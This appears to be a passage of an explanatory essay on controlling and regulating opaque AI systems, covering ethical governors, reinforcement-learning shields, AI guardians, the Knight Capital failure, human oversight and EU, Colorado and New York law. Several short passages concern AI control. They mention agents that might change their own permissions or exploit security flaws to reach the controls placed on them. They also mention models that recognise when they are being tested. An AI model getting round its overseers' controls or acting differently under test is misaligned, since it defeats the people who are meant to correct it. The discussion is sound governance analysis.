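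Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an "ethical governor" of this kind for armed robots. When the robot's controller proposes to fire, the governor checks the proposal against a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of the mission, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, and a list of obligations, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. The governor allows the attack only if it violates no prohibition and fulfils at least one obligation. It then searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that does the least harm to bystanders. If that harm is still too great for the importance of the target, the governor blocks the attack.

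In 2009 the team described two simulated missions with a drone. In the first, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the rules protected cemeteries as cultural property. In the second, the drone found a convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a release position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed this risk because its table of acceptable harm permitted some civilian casualties for a target of that importance. The team had invented the table and the weapon data for the demonstration.

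To apply these rules, the governor needs information on who is a soldier, where the protected buildings are and how far each weapon's effects reach. The team assumed that robots would eventually identify targets accurately, with a measure of certainty. If a neural network identifies the targets, the governor depends on a black box, and a ban on attacking hospitals does not protect a hospital that the network has classified as a barracks. Arkin told Hyman, a science writer, that he did not know whether the US Department of Defense would use the design. He told Robohub that his group had developed another version for health care.

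Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, offer a mathematical guarantee for systems that learn by trial and error. Their "shield" needs a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen over time, and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. A program treats the situation as a game against the environment and finds the states from which the system can always avoid breaking the rule, even if the environment makes the worst moves the model allows. The shield then permits only actions that keep the system in those states.

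Their example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. A learning agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. If the agent opens the valve at 93 litres, the worst case after three seconds is

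93 + 3 × 2 = 99 litres

which is safe. At 94 litres the tank could reach 100, so the shield does not allow the agent to open the valve above 93. For the same reason, it does not allow the agent to close the valve below 4 litres. From 3 litres, an outflow of 1 litre a second would empty the tank before the valve could open again.

The shield therefore acts before anything has visibly gone wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this with a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before it reaches the edge. A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice with a safe one. Neither version requires information about how the agent chooses.

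Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simple grid worlds, a driving simulation, a submarine video game and a simulation of the tank. The shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded one was still crashing when training ended. Shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones in all four settings and usually learned faster. However, an agent that trains with a correcting shield may still choose unsafe actions at the end of training, because the shield has always replaced them. The shield then has to stay on whenever the agent is in use.

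The guarantee also depends on the model of the environment. If the pipe could actually deliver 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102 and overflow the tank, even though the shield had worked as designed. A few numbers can describe a water tank, but nobody has a comparable model of what people will do after reading a chatbot's answer, or a formal definition of harmful advice.

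Deployers can still set firm limits on what a language model does through its tools. In May 2026, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of financial regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, IOSCO warns in the toolkit that a badly configured AI agent may leak sensitive data if it has access to that data, encounters malicious content from outside and can communicate externally. A bank can remove any of these permissions without understanding the model. For example, if an agent can read customers' files but has no way to send messages outside the bank, it cannot email those files to a criminal.

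This only works if the agent cannot change its own permissions. The water tank's controller has no way to reach the shield, but according to the toolkit, some leading AI models can find and exploit security flaws on their own. A bank that runs such a model needs to keep the controls on systems the model cannot access, and test whether it can break into them.

### Using one AI system to check another

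When nobody can write a rule in logic, another AI system may be able to check whether the rule is followed. Amitai Etzioni and Oren Etzioni call such checking systems "AI guardians" in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (Communications of the ACM). Their article *Keeping AI Legal* argues that human inspectors cannot do this work unaided, because AI programs make many decisions on their own, lack transparency and may change often.

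The Etzionis describe several kinds of guardian. A monitor would travel in a self-driving car and keep it from learning to speed by copying human drivers. An interrogator would investigate why a company's drones kept crashing. After hackers had repeatedly broken into a military contractor's computers, an enforcer might warn the contractor and, if it ignored the warnings, tell its clients. An "ethics bot" would infer a person's values from their past behaviour and apply them to the machines they own, for example by telling their financial software to invest in green companies.

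These guardians need different kinds of information. The monitor needs the car's speed and the local speed limit, and anyone can check both. The ethics bot has to work out a person's values, and behaviour is an uncertain guide to them. Someone who drives to work every day may care a great deal about the environment but live somewhere with no buses.

The Etzionis argue that a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees, as long as that system cannot outwit it. They compare it to a household circuit breaker, which is much simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects but very reliable. The comparison works for the speed monitor because speed, like electric current, is a single quantity that can be measured directly. But a guardian that looks for harmful advice has to judge the meaning of text, so it will probably be a learned system that makes mistakes of its own.

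Those mistakes matter most when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an AI agent takes 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a guardian catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It catches 99 harmful actions and misses one, but it also flags 999 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. If the guardian blocks everything it flags, 999 legitimate actions fail each day. If people review the alarms instead, they have 1,098 to check each day.

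A second guardian adds little if it misses the same harmful actions as the first, which may happen if both learned from similar data. Two guardians that each miss 1% of harmful actions will together miss one in 10,000 only if their mistakes are independent.

The Etzionis ask who should guard the guardians and answer that people should have the final say and that every system, including the guardians, should have an off switch. Their article is a call for research, and they did not build or test a guardian.

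### Stopping a system in time

An off switch helps only if someone uses it in time. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that it did not stop in time. The software was conventional, readable code rather than a learned system, but the case is relevant here because the controls Knight lacked would have worked without anyone reading the code.

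*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out what happened. Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the stock exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. The function had originally stopped sending orders once the customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter this depended on to another part of the program and did not retest the function.

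Before the market opened, Knight received 212 customer orders that went to the eighth server. Once trading began, that server sent out smaller orders for them without stopping. Over about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. The loss works out at about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

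Knight had several chances to stop this. Before trading began, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that referred to the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

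The staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control for comparing the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. If a customer asks for 1,000 shares and the router has bought 1,000, any further purchase for that customer is a mistake. A simple program can detect this and halt the router, whether a programmer wrote the routing rule or a neural network learned it. The firm also had no automatic stop linked to its total financial exposure. A rule adopted in 2010 required brokers to have controls of this kind from 2011. The SEC (2013) announced a $12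 million settlement with Knight in its first enforcement action under that rule.

The router could have stopped safely at any moment, but not every system can. The Etzionis mention complaints about automatic emergency brakes that stop cars for no reason, which endangers the drivers behind. A hospital that switches off its sepsis model loses the correct warnings along with the false ones. Before installing an off switch, the deployer therefore needs to decide what will take over, such as a driver, a simpler program or the hospital's older procedure, and make sure it is ready.

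### Recording what a system did

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system should carry an "ethical black box". Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators would need these records to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public would be unlikely to trust robots without them.

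A recorder allows investigators to repeat what a neural network did, even though they still cannot read the network. For a lending model, the bank would need to store the applicant's data, the output and the exact version of the parameters. An investigator could then run the same model on the same data, change one fact at a time and see what would have reversed the decision. This would be impossible if the bank had retrained the model and kept no copy of the old version. For a language model, the record should also include the instructions it received, any random choices made in producing the answer and every action it took through its tools. The model's written reasoning is worth keeping too, although it may leave out what influenced the answer.

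Recording everything a system does creates privacy problems. A robot that helps in someone's home would record that person's private life, and a bank's records would contain its customers' finances. The deployer has to decide who may see the records and how long to keep them. The EU's AI Act will settle part of this by requiring logs from high-risk systems.

A record also cannot help stop harm in progress unless somebody reads it. The 97 emails at Knight Capital accurately recorded the fault before it cost the firm any money.

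### People as supervisors

Many organisations rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026) describes the IOSCO toolkit as non-binding and says that it covers systems from traditional machine learning to AI agents. The toolkit distinguishes four levels of human involvement, which Mondaq sets out. The loan examples here are additions:

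| Level | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-control | The system cannot act on its output, and a person uses or ignores it at their discretion | A loan officer looks at a score and makes her own decision |
| Human-in-the-loop | The system acts only if a person approves | The system prepares a refusal, and an officer has to sign it |
| Human-on-the-loop | The system acts unless a person objects | The system sends refusals at 5 pm unless an officer stops them |
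| Human-out-of-the-loop | The system acts without human involvement | The system refuses applicants immediately |

A system's speed limits which of these levels are possible. Knight's router made nearly 1,500 trades a second, so nobody could have approved them individually. Its staff could only watch and intervene, and their monitoring screen was too slow and showed too little.

Even with enough time, people are often poor at noticing when a system is wrong. In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded from the research on such oversight that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He also argued that these policies do harm by making it easier for agencies to justify using flawed algorithms and to blame frontline staff when something goes wrong.

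Experts also follow a machine's advice too readily, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The radiologists gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

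Other studies have found more mixed results. In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. Part of the problem may therefore be that people defer to advice in general.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families for risk of child abuse or neglect, for a time calculated some scores incorrectly. De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that call screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. This gives some grounds for optimism about human supervision, but the screeners had other information about each family, including what the caller had told them. Someone who sees only the model's output has much less chance of noticing a mistake.

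A simple calculation shows how good a supervisor has to be. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the chance that the supervisor corrects a wrong output, and f the chance that she overrides a correct one and so introduces a mistake. The final error rate is

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases, and the supervisor catches half of its mistakes but also overrides 3% of its correct outputs. The final error rate is 2.5% + 2.85% = 5.35%, which is slightly worse than without her. Supervision reduces the number of errors only if

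h/f > (1 − e)/e

For this model, she has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. If the model is wrong in only 1% of cases, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. Supervisors therefore find it harder to improve a system as it becomes more accurate. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 experiments, fits this pattern. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses came where the AI alone did better than the people alone.

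The formula counts all mistakes equally, which is often wrong. If a missed cancer does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary follow-up test, a doctor's review is worthwhile if she catches half of the cancers the system misses, even if she orders many extra tests. The same reasoning supports requiring human approval for rare, irreversible actions, such as firing a weapon, where an unnecessary delay may do little harm compared with a wrongful death.

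*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that executives at the Bank of England and IOSCO consider human checks on individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want financial firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process instead. The IOSCO toolkit does not reject human oversight, but it warns about automation bias and suggests asking whether overseers understand the system's design and limitations.

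Green goes further and proposes that a government agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then show evidence that the planned human oversight works. He also proposes that the public be able to review both arguments before the agency goes ahead. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, whereas most of the policies he reviewed were based on the assumption that a human overseer would help.

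An organisation can collect that evidence while the system is in use. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays their staff inspect, and count how many the staff notice. A bank could similarly test its officers with applications where the model's output is known to be wrong, mixed into their normal workload. It could also have a second officer recheck a sample of the outputs the first officer overrode. From these two tests, the bank could estimate h and f, and so determine whether its supervisors were removing more mistakes than they added.

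## Legal powers over opaque systems

A bank can plant known errors among its loan officers' cases to see how many they catch, but it may prefer not to run this test if it expects a poor result. Legislators can require it to. They have six main kinds of power over a black-box algorithm, and these powers differ in what somebody has to know about the system and in when they take effect.

| Power | What somebody has to know | When it acts | Main weakness so far |
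|---|---|---|---|
| Right to an explanation | Which facts decided one case | After the decision | A single case cannot reveal a pattern |
| Compulsory audit | How outputs differ across many cases | At intervals, before or during use | Companies can decide that the law does not cover them |
| Approval before use | How well the system does a stated job | Before use | The system or its setting may change later |
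| Duties to log, supervise and report | What the system did, and when it went wrong | During use | The EU has postponed its main duties |
| Liability | That a defect or someone's fault caused the harm | After harm | Victims may not notice the harm or be able to prove its cause |
| Prohibition | What the system is for, or what it produces | Before or during use | Narrow bans leave most uses alone |

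### Explanations under European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

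Credit agencies had an obvious way around these articles, because they calculate scores but leave lending decisions to banks. When a German woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency SCHUFA about her score, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy, and added that its business customers made the decisions.

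The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), ruling that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If only the bank's final step counted as a decision, the credit agency would not have to explain anything, and the bank would generally lack the information to do so.

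The ruling does not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision. If a bank refuses 98 out of 100 applicants with a low score, the score plainly determines the outcome. If it refuses 60, the bank can argue that its officers use their own judgement. Banks therefore have a reason to have officers sign refusals they have barely read, and research on human oversight suggests that such reviews would correct few mistakes.

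In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she needed the formula, the data about her, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

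The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not satisfy this right. A company must explain the calculation even when it is complex.

This is easy to apply to the three-variable loan formula. A company using a neural network has the formula and can list every step, but perhaps nobody can state the principles. The Court suggested, however, that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank can produce this kind of counterfactual explanation without understanding its network.

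The Court also held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore invalid. An authority that received a network's parameters could not read them either, but it could run the network and check whether the company's explanation was true.

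Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to an explanation that applies whether or not a decision was fully automated. It covers decisions with significant adverse effects that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit and employment. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A loan applicant could therefore demand an explanation even if a loan officer had seriously considered the score before refusing her.

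The AI Act's start dates alone do not settle when she can use this right. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Under the amended *Article 113*, most of the Act, including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply to uses such as credit only from 2 December 2027. An applicant could argue that the right already applies because the Act's annex lists credit scoring. The bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

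### Colorado's change of course

In 2024 Colorado passed what was then the most comprehensive AI law of any American state. It required companies to act against algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked the law's enforcement in April 2026 while a legal challenge was pending. Colorado repealed and replaced the law in May, before it took effect. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (Goodwin, 2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, which also motivated the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws.

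The new statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. The statute covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and public benefits, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This threshold is lower than the GDPR's "based solely on automated processing", so human approval alone does not exempt a decision.

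A company must tell people in advance that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the system's role in it. The company must also offer a simple way to ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. The person can correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, but the company has to provide that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

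The human reviewer must be able to understand the principal factors behind the output, consider the available evidence and avoid defaulting to the machine's answer. But the Colorado statute does not expressly require the company to tell the applicant those factors. She may learn that a scoring model influenced her refusal and that it used her payment history, but not that her two missed payments made the difference. The attorney general is due to write more detailed rules on these notices by January 2027, which might narrow the gap. Federal law already requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing a loan, so a bank's customer should receive more than the statute guarantees.

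Colorado also treats trade secrets differently from the EU. A company may withhold them as long as it tells the applicant it has done so. The statute does not require the company to show them to a court or regulator first, so the applicant has no routine way to find out whether the claim is justified.

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Other state laws still forbid discrimination, and under the statute, using an automated system is no defence. But discrimination usually shows up only when someone compares many decisions, and a refused applicant sees only her own. The earlier law would have required companies to look for discrimination across their decisions, while the new one gives each person some information about her own case and leaves open who will compare the decisions.

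Only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure duties and consumer rights. He must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation that he thinks it can correct, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The law covers most large lenders, landlords and employers in the state. For the first year the legislature set aside $46,190, assuming the extra work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days a week.

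### Compulsory audits

An audit can find the patterns that individual explanations miss. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to commission an independent audit before they use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion, and to repeat it every year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group. If a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 150 of 500 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is

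0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

The auditor needs only the tool's outputs and the applicants' sex, race and ethnicity. Employment regulators in the United States have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and go on using the tool. Publishing it still carries a risk for the employer, because rejected applicants' lawyers can read it too.

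In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has judged that its tool falls outside the rules, or has ignored the rules.

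The city had the power to investigate but rarely used it. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Relying on complaints was a poor way to enforce this law because rejected applicants rarely know that a tool ranked them.

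The EU's Digital Services Act is clearer about who it covers. Once the European Commission has designated them, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. They must publish the results, and the auditor may not have sold them related services during the previous year. The platform still chooses the auditor, but the Commission can directly demand data and explanations of the platform's algorithms. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It had opened the investigation almost a year before the platforms published their first audits, so the case is better evidence for giving regulators their own powers than for requiring audits.

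Auditors also need permission to hold the right data. A bank that does not know its applicants' ethnic origin will struggle to test for discrimination, but European privacy law restricts collecting this information. The AI Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, extends this exception to deployers and to other kinds of AI, provided the data are strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. The extension allows more audits but does not require them.

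Legal powers are weaker over the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must describe how they use outside evaluators, but they do not have to undergo an outside audit. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so no regulator can penalise a company that dismisses its auditor or ignores the findings.

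### Approval before use

Audits usually examine systems already in use, or leave the decision about release to the developer. A regulator with approval power can keep a system off the market until the developer produces enough evidence. In the United States, the FDA has this power over medical devices. It does not need to understand how a network reads a scan, as long as the manufacturer can show that the network is safe and effective for a stated purpose.

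Opacity can determine whether software needs approval. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that advise doctors, provided the doctor can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the program. A readable checklist may therefore be exempt while a black box giving the same advice is not. This distinction is sensible because a doctor who can check the reasoning provides some of the protection that the regulator otherwise would.

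Regulators can approve a device on little evidence. Most AI devices reach the American market after their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often requires no new clinical trial. Lee, Dai and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that 60 of 950 authorised AI devices had been recalled, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The FDA had missed these faults when it authorised the devices, but it at least had a list of the devices and the power to act. Hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model without FDA authorisation, and its weaknesses became widely known only when outside researchers tested it.

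The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a similar agency for other software in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He compared complex algorithms to drugs, which can work well even when nobody fully understands why, and can do harm that is hard to trace. Before 1938, American companies could sell a new medicine without showing the government that it was safe. Congress changed this after a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people.

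The agency Tutt proposed would classify algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are and by the harm they could do, and set standards for testing and performance. The most dangerous would need approval before sale, but many would need only disclosure or no special treatment. He thought courts would struggle to deal with these systems one injury at a time, because it would be hard to establish what an algorithm had done and who was responsible. A single expert agency could learn from all the cases together.

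The comparison with drugs works best for a system with one task. A manufacturer can test a mammogram reader on mammograms and count the cancers it misses. A general-purpose language model may both draft letters and give legal advice, and no trial could cover everything its users will ask. An agency could instead approve particular uses, such as advice on New York City's business rules, but somebody would have to stop people from using the model for anything else.

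Drugs stay the same after approval, but developers retrain models. Since 2022, American law has let manufacturers of medical devices submit a plan describing future changes to a device and how they will test those changes. Once the FDA has approved the plan, they can make the changes without a new application. This suits software that reads medical scans and needs retraining for a new type of scanner. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a language model whose next version may have abilities that nobody predicted.

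Under the AI Act, high-risk systems will need a conformity assessment before sale, but for most of the uses the Act lists, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. A bank that builds its own loan model would certify its own work, and a regulator would normally check it only later, if at all. Products that already need outside certification under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, will still need it.

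### Duties while a system is in use

The AI Act makes several of the external controls from the previous section legal requirements for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and follow how the systems operate. Related articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a loan. If the borrower first misses a payment a year later, raising doubts about the bank's decision, the bank may already have deleted the record of how it approved the loan.

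Article 14 requires developers to design a system so that the people supervising it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Supervisors must also remain aware of automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy, and the article does not set a minimum share of errors that they must catch. A bank could probably comply with the article on paper without measuring whether its supervisors remove more mistakes than they add.

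Under Article 72, the provider must collect data on how a system performs throughout its life and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. This duty would matter most in the example of the polluted district, where a factory closes and an accurate cancer model becomes unreliable. A separate article requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them.

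Most of these duties are not yet in force. The amended Article 113 postpones the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 12 and 14, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review notes that the December 2027 date covers AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Article 72 is not among the postponed provisions, but it requires providers to check compliance with rules that do not yet apply, so it will have little effect until they do.

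The EU said it delayed the rules because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late, as were the national bodies meant to check compliance. Postponing a rule is easier to defend than enforcing one that nobody can interpret, but it leaves people affected by these systems without its protection for 16 more months. The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support their staff's learning.

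General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are on a different timetable. Their providers have had to document them since August 2025, and providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents, test a model and, if necessary, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Its access can include the source code as well as ordinary queries, which is closer to the white-box access that researchers want for auditors.

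Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission department responsible for these models. The powers are too new for their results to show much. On paper, they allow outside evaluation without an invitation from the developer. A model may still recognise that it is being tested, although an official with internal access has more ways to check for this.

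### Liability after harm

Under liability law, people who have been harmed can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to prevent harm by whatever method works best. This does not require a regulator to know anything in advance. But opaque systems make these claims hard to prove. A patient may know that a diagnostic program missed her tumour, but to win she normally has to show that the program was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

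The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for people harmed by opaque software to prove their claims. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and counts software as a product. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the presumed fact is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. These rules make the party that chose to build the system bear the consequences of its opacity, which seems fairer than leaving them with the person harmed.

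But the directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, not a refused loan or a lost job. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made some other claims easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025. An applicant who suspects discrimination has to rely on older laws. If a model refuses a woman but approves a man with the same record, she will probably never learn of his approval, so she may have no reason to suspect discrimination.

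When a claim succeeds, the developer and the deployer may each blame the other. Colorado's new statute requires courts to divide fault in discrimination cases between them according to how much each contributed. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, except that a developer may do so if the deployer misused its system. This prevents a large software company from selling a biased hiring tool and leaving a small employer to pay all the damages. The statute also gives developers a reason to state precisely what their systems are for.

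### Prohibition

Legislators can ban a use that no amount of testing or supervision would make acceptable. The AI Act has banned several practices since February 2025, including harmful social scoring and most systems that infer the emotions of workers or students. Regulators can usually recognise these practices from a system's purpose. For example, an employer must not install a camera system to read its staff's emotions, whether the system is a neural network or a short list of rules.

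The AI Act's bans can be narrow. One covers systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, but not tools that support a human assessment based on facts linked to criminal activity. A sentencing tool like COMPAS, which takes account of a defendant's criminal record and advises a judge, would therefore have a good chance of escaping the ban, even if its developer kept the formula secret. The Act does not ban any system merely for being opaque. Rudin's proposal would go further by forbidding black boxes in some high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model does equally well.

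From 2 December 2026 the EU also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can also apply to general image generators that are capable of producing such material. According to the regulation's preamble, a provider breaks the law if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. Suitable measures include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output.

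A regulator can apply most of this test without seeing inside the network. If an authorised tester enters an ordinary request ten times and gets a forbidden image eight times, the result is reproducible. Judging whether the safeguards were adequate is harder, because the preamble requires them to match the state of the art and to prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, but gives no acceptable rate. A provider whose system still produces one forbidden image in 100,000 attempts could argue that it has complied, even though ten million such requests would produce about 100 forbidden images.

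## What ethical behaviour would mean in a learned system

A legislator can ban an image generator from producing certain pictures, and a tester can count how often it does. Most of what people expect from a decent nurse or loan officer is harder to measure, and nobody can write a rule for every situation they face. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, therefore ask whether a system could learn to behave this way, and the answer depends on what would count as success.

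In 2006 the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of machine:

- An ethical-impact agent has effects that matter ethically, whether or not anyone intended them. Every lending model is one.
- An implicit ethical agent stays within ethical limits because its designers built it that way. A car with a fixed speed limiter is an example.
- An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and reasons from them to a decision. The governor for armed robots, with its lists of prohibitions and obligations, comes close.
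- A full ethical agent makes moral judgements as a person does, with consciousness, intentions and free will.

Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit ethical agents, but expected this to be extremely difficult without a better understanding of ethics, machine learning and cognition. In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen set a standard they call functional morality, which falls short of full agency. A machine meets it by keeping track of the harm it might do and the duties it might neglect, and adjusting its behaviour accordingly.

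Neural networks are hard to place on Moor's list. If a hospital trains one on nurses' past decisions about which emergency patients to treat first, the network has ethical effects, but nobody has built limits or principles into it. A language model can write several paragraphs about fairness, which looks like explicit reasoning, but its written reasoning may leave out what produced the answer.

### Rules from above and learning from cases

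*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) divides the ways of building ethical machines into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. In a top-down approach, designers program an ethical theory or a code of conduct into the machine. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples, feedback or simulated evolution. Hybrids combine the two.

Allen and colleagues noted that these strategies need different criteria for success. If a hospital programs its system never to consider whether a patient can pay, an auditor can check each decision against that rule. If the system has learned from nurses' decisions, the auditor has no such rule and can only compare the system's choices with what people think it should have done.

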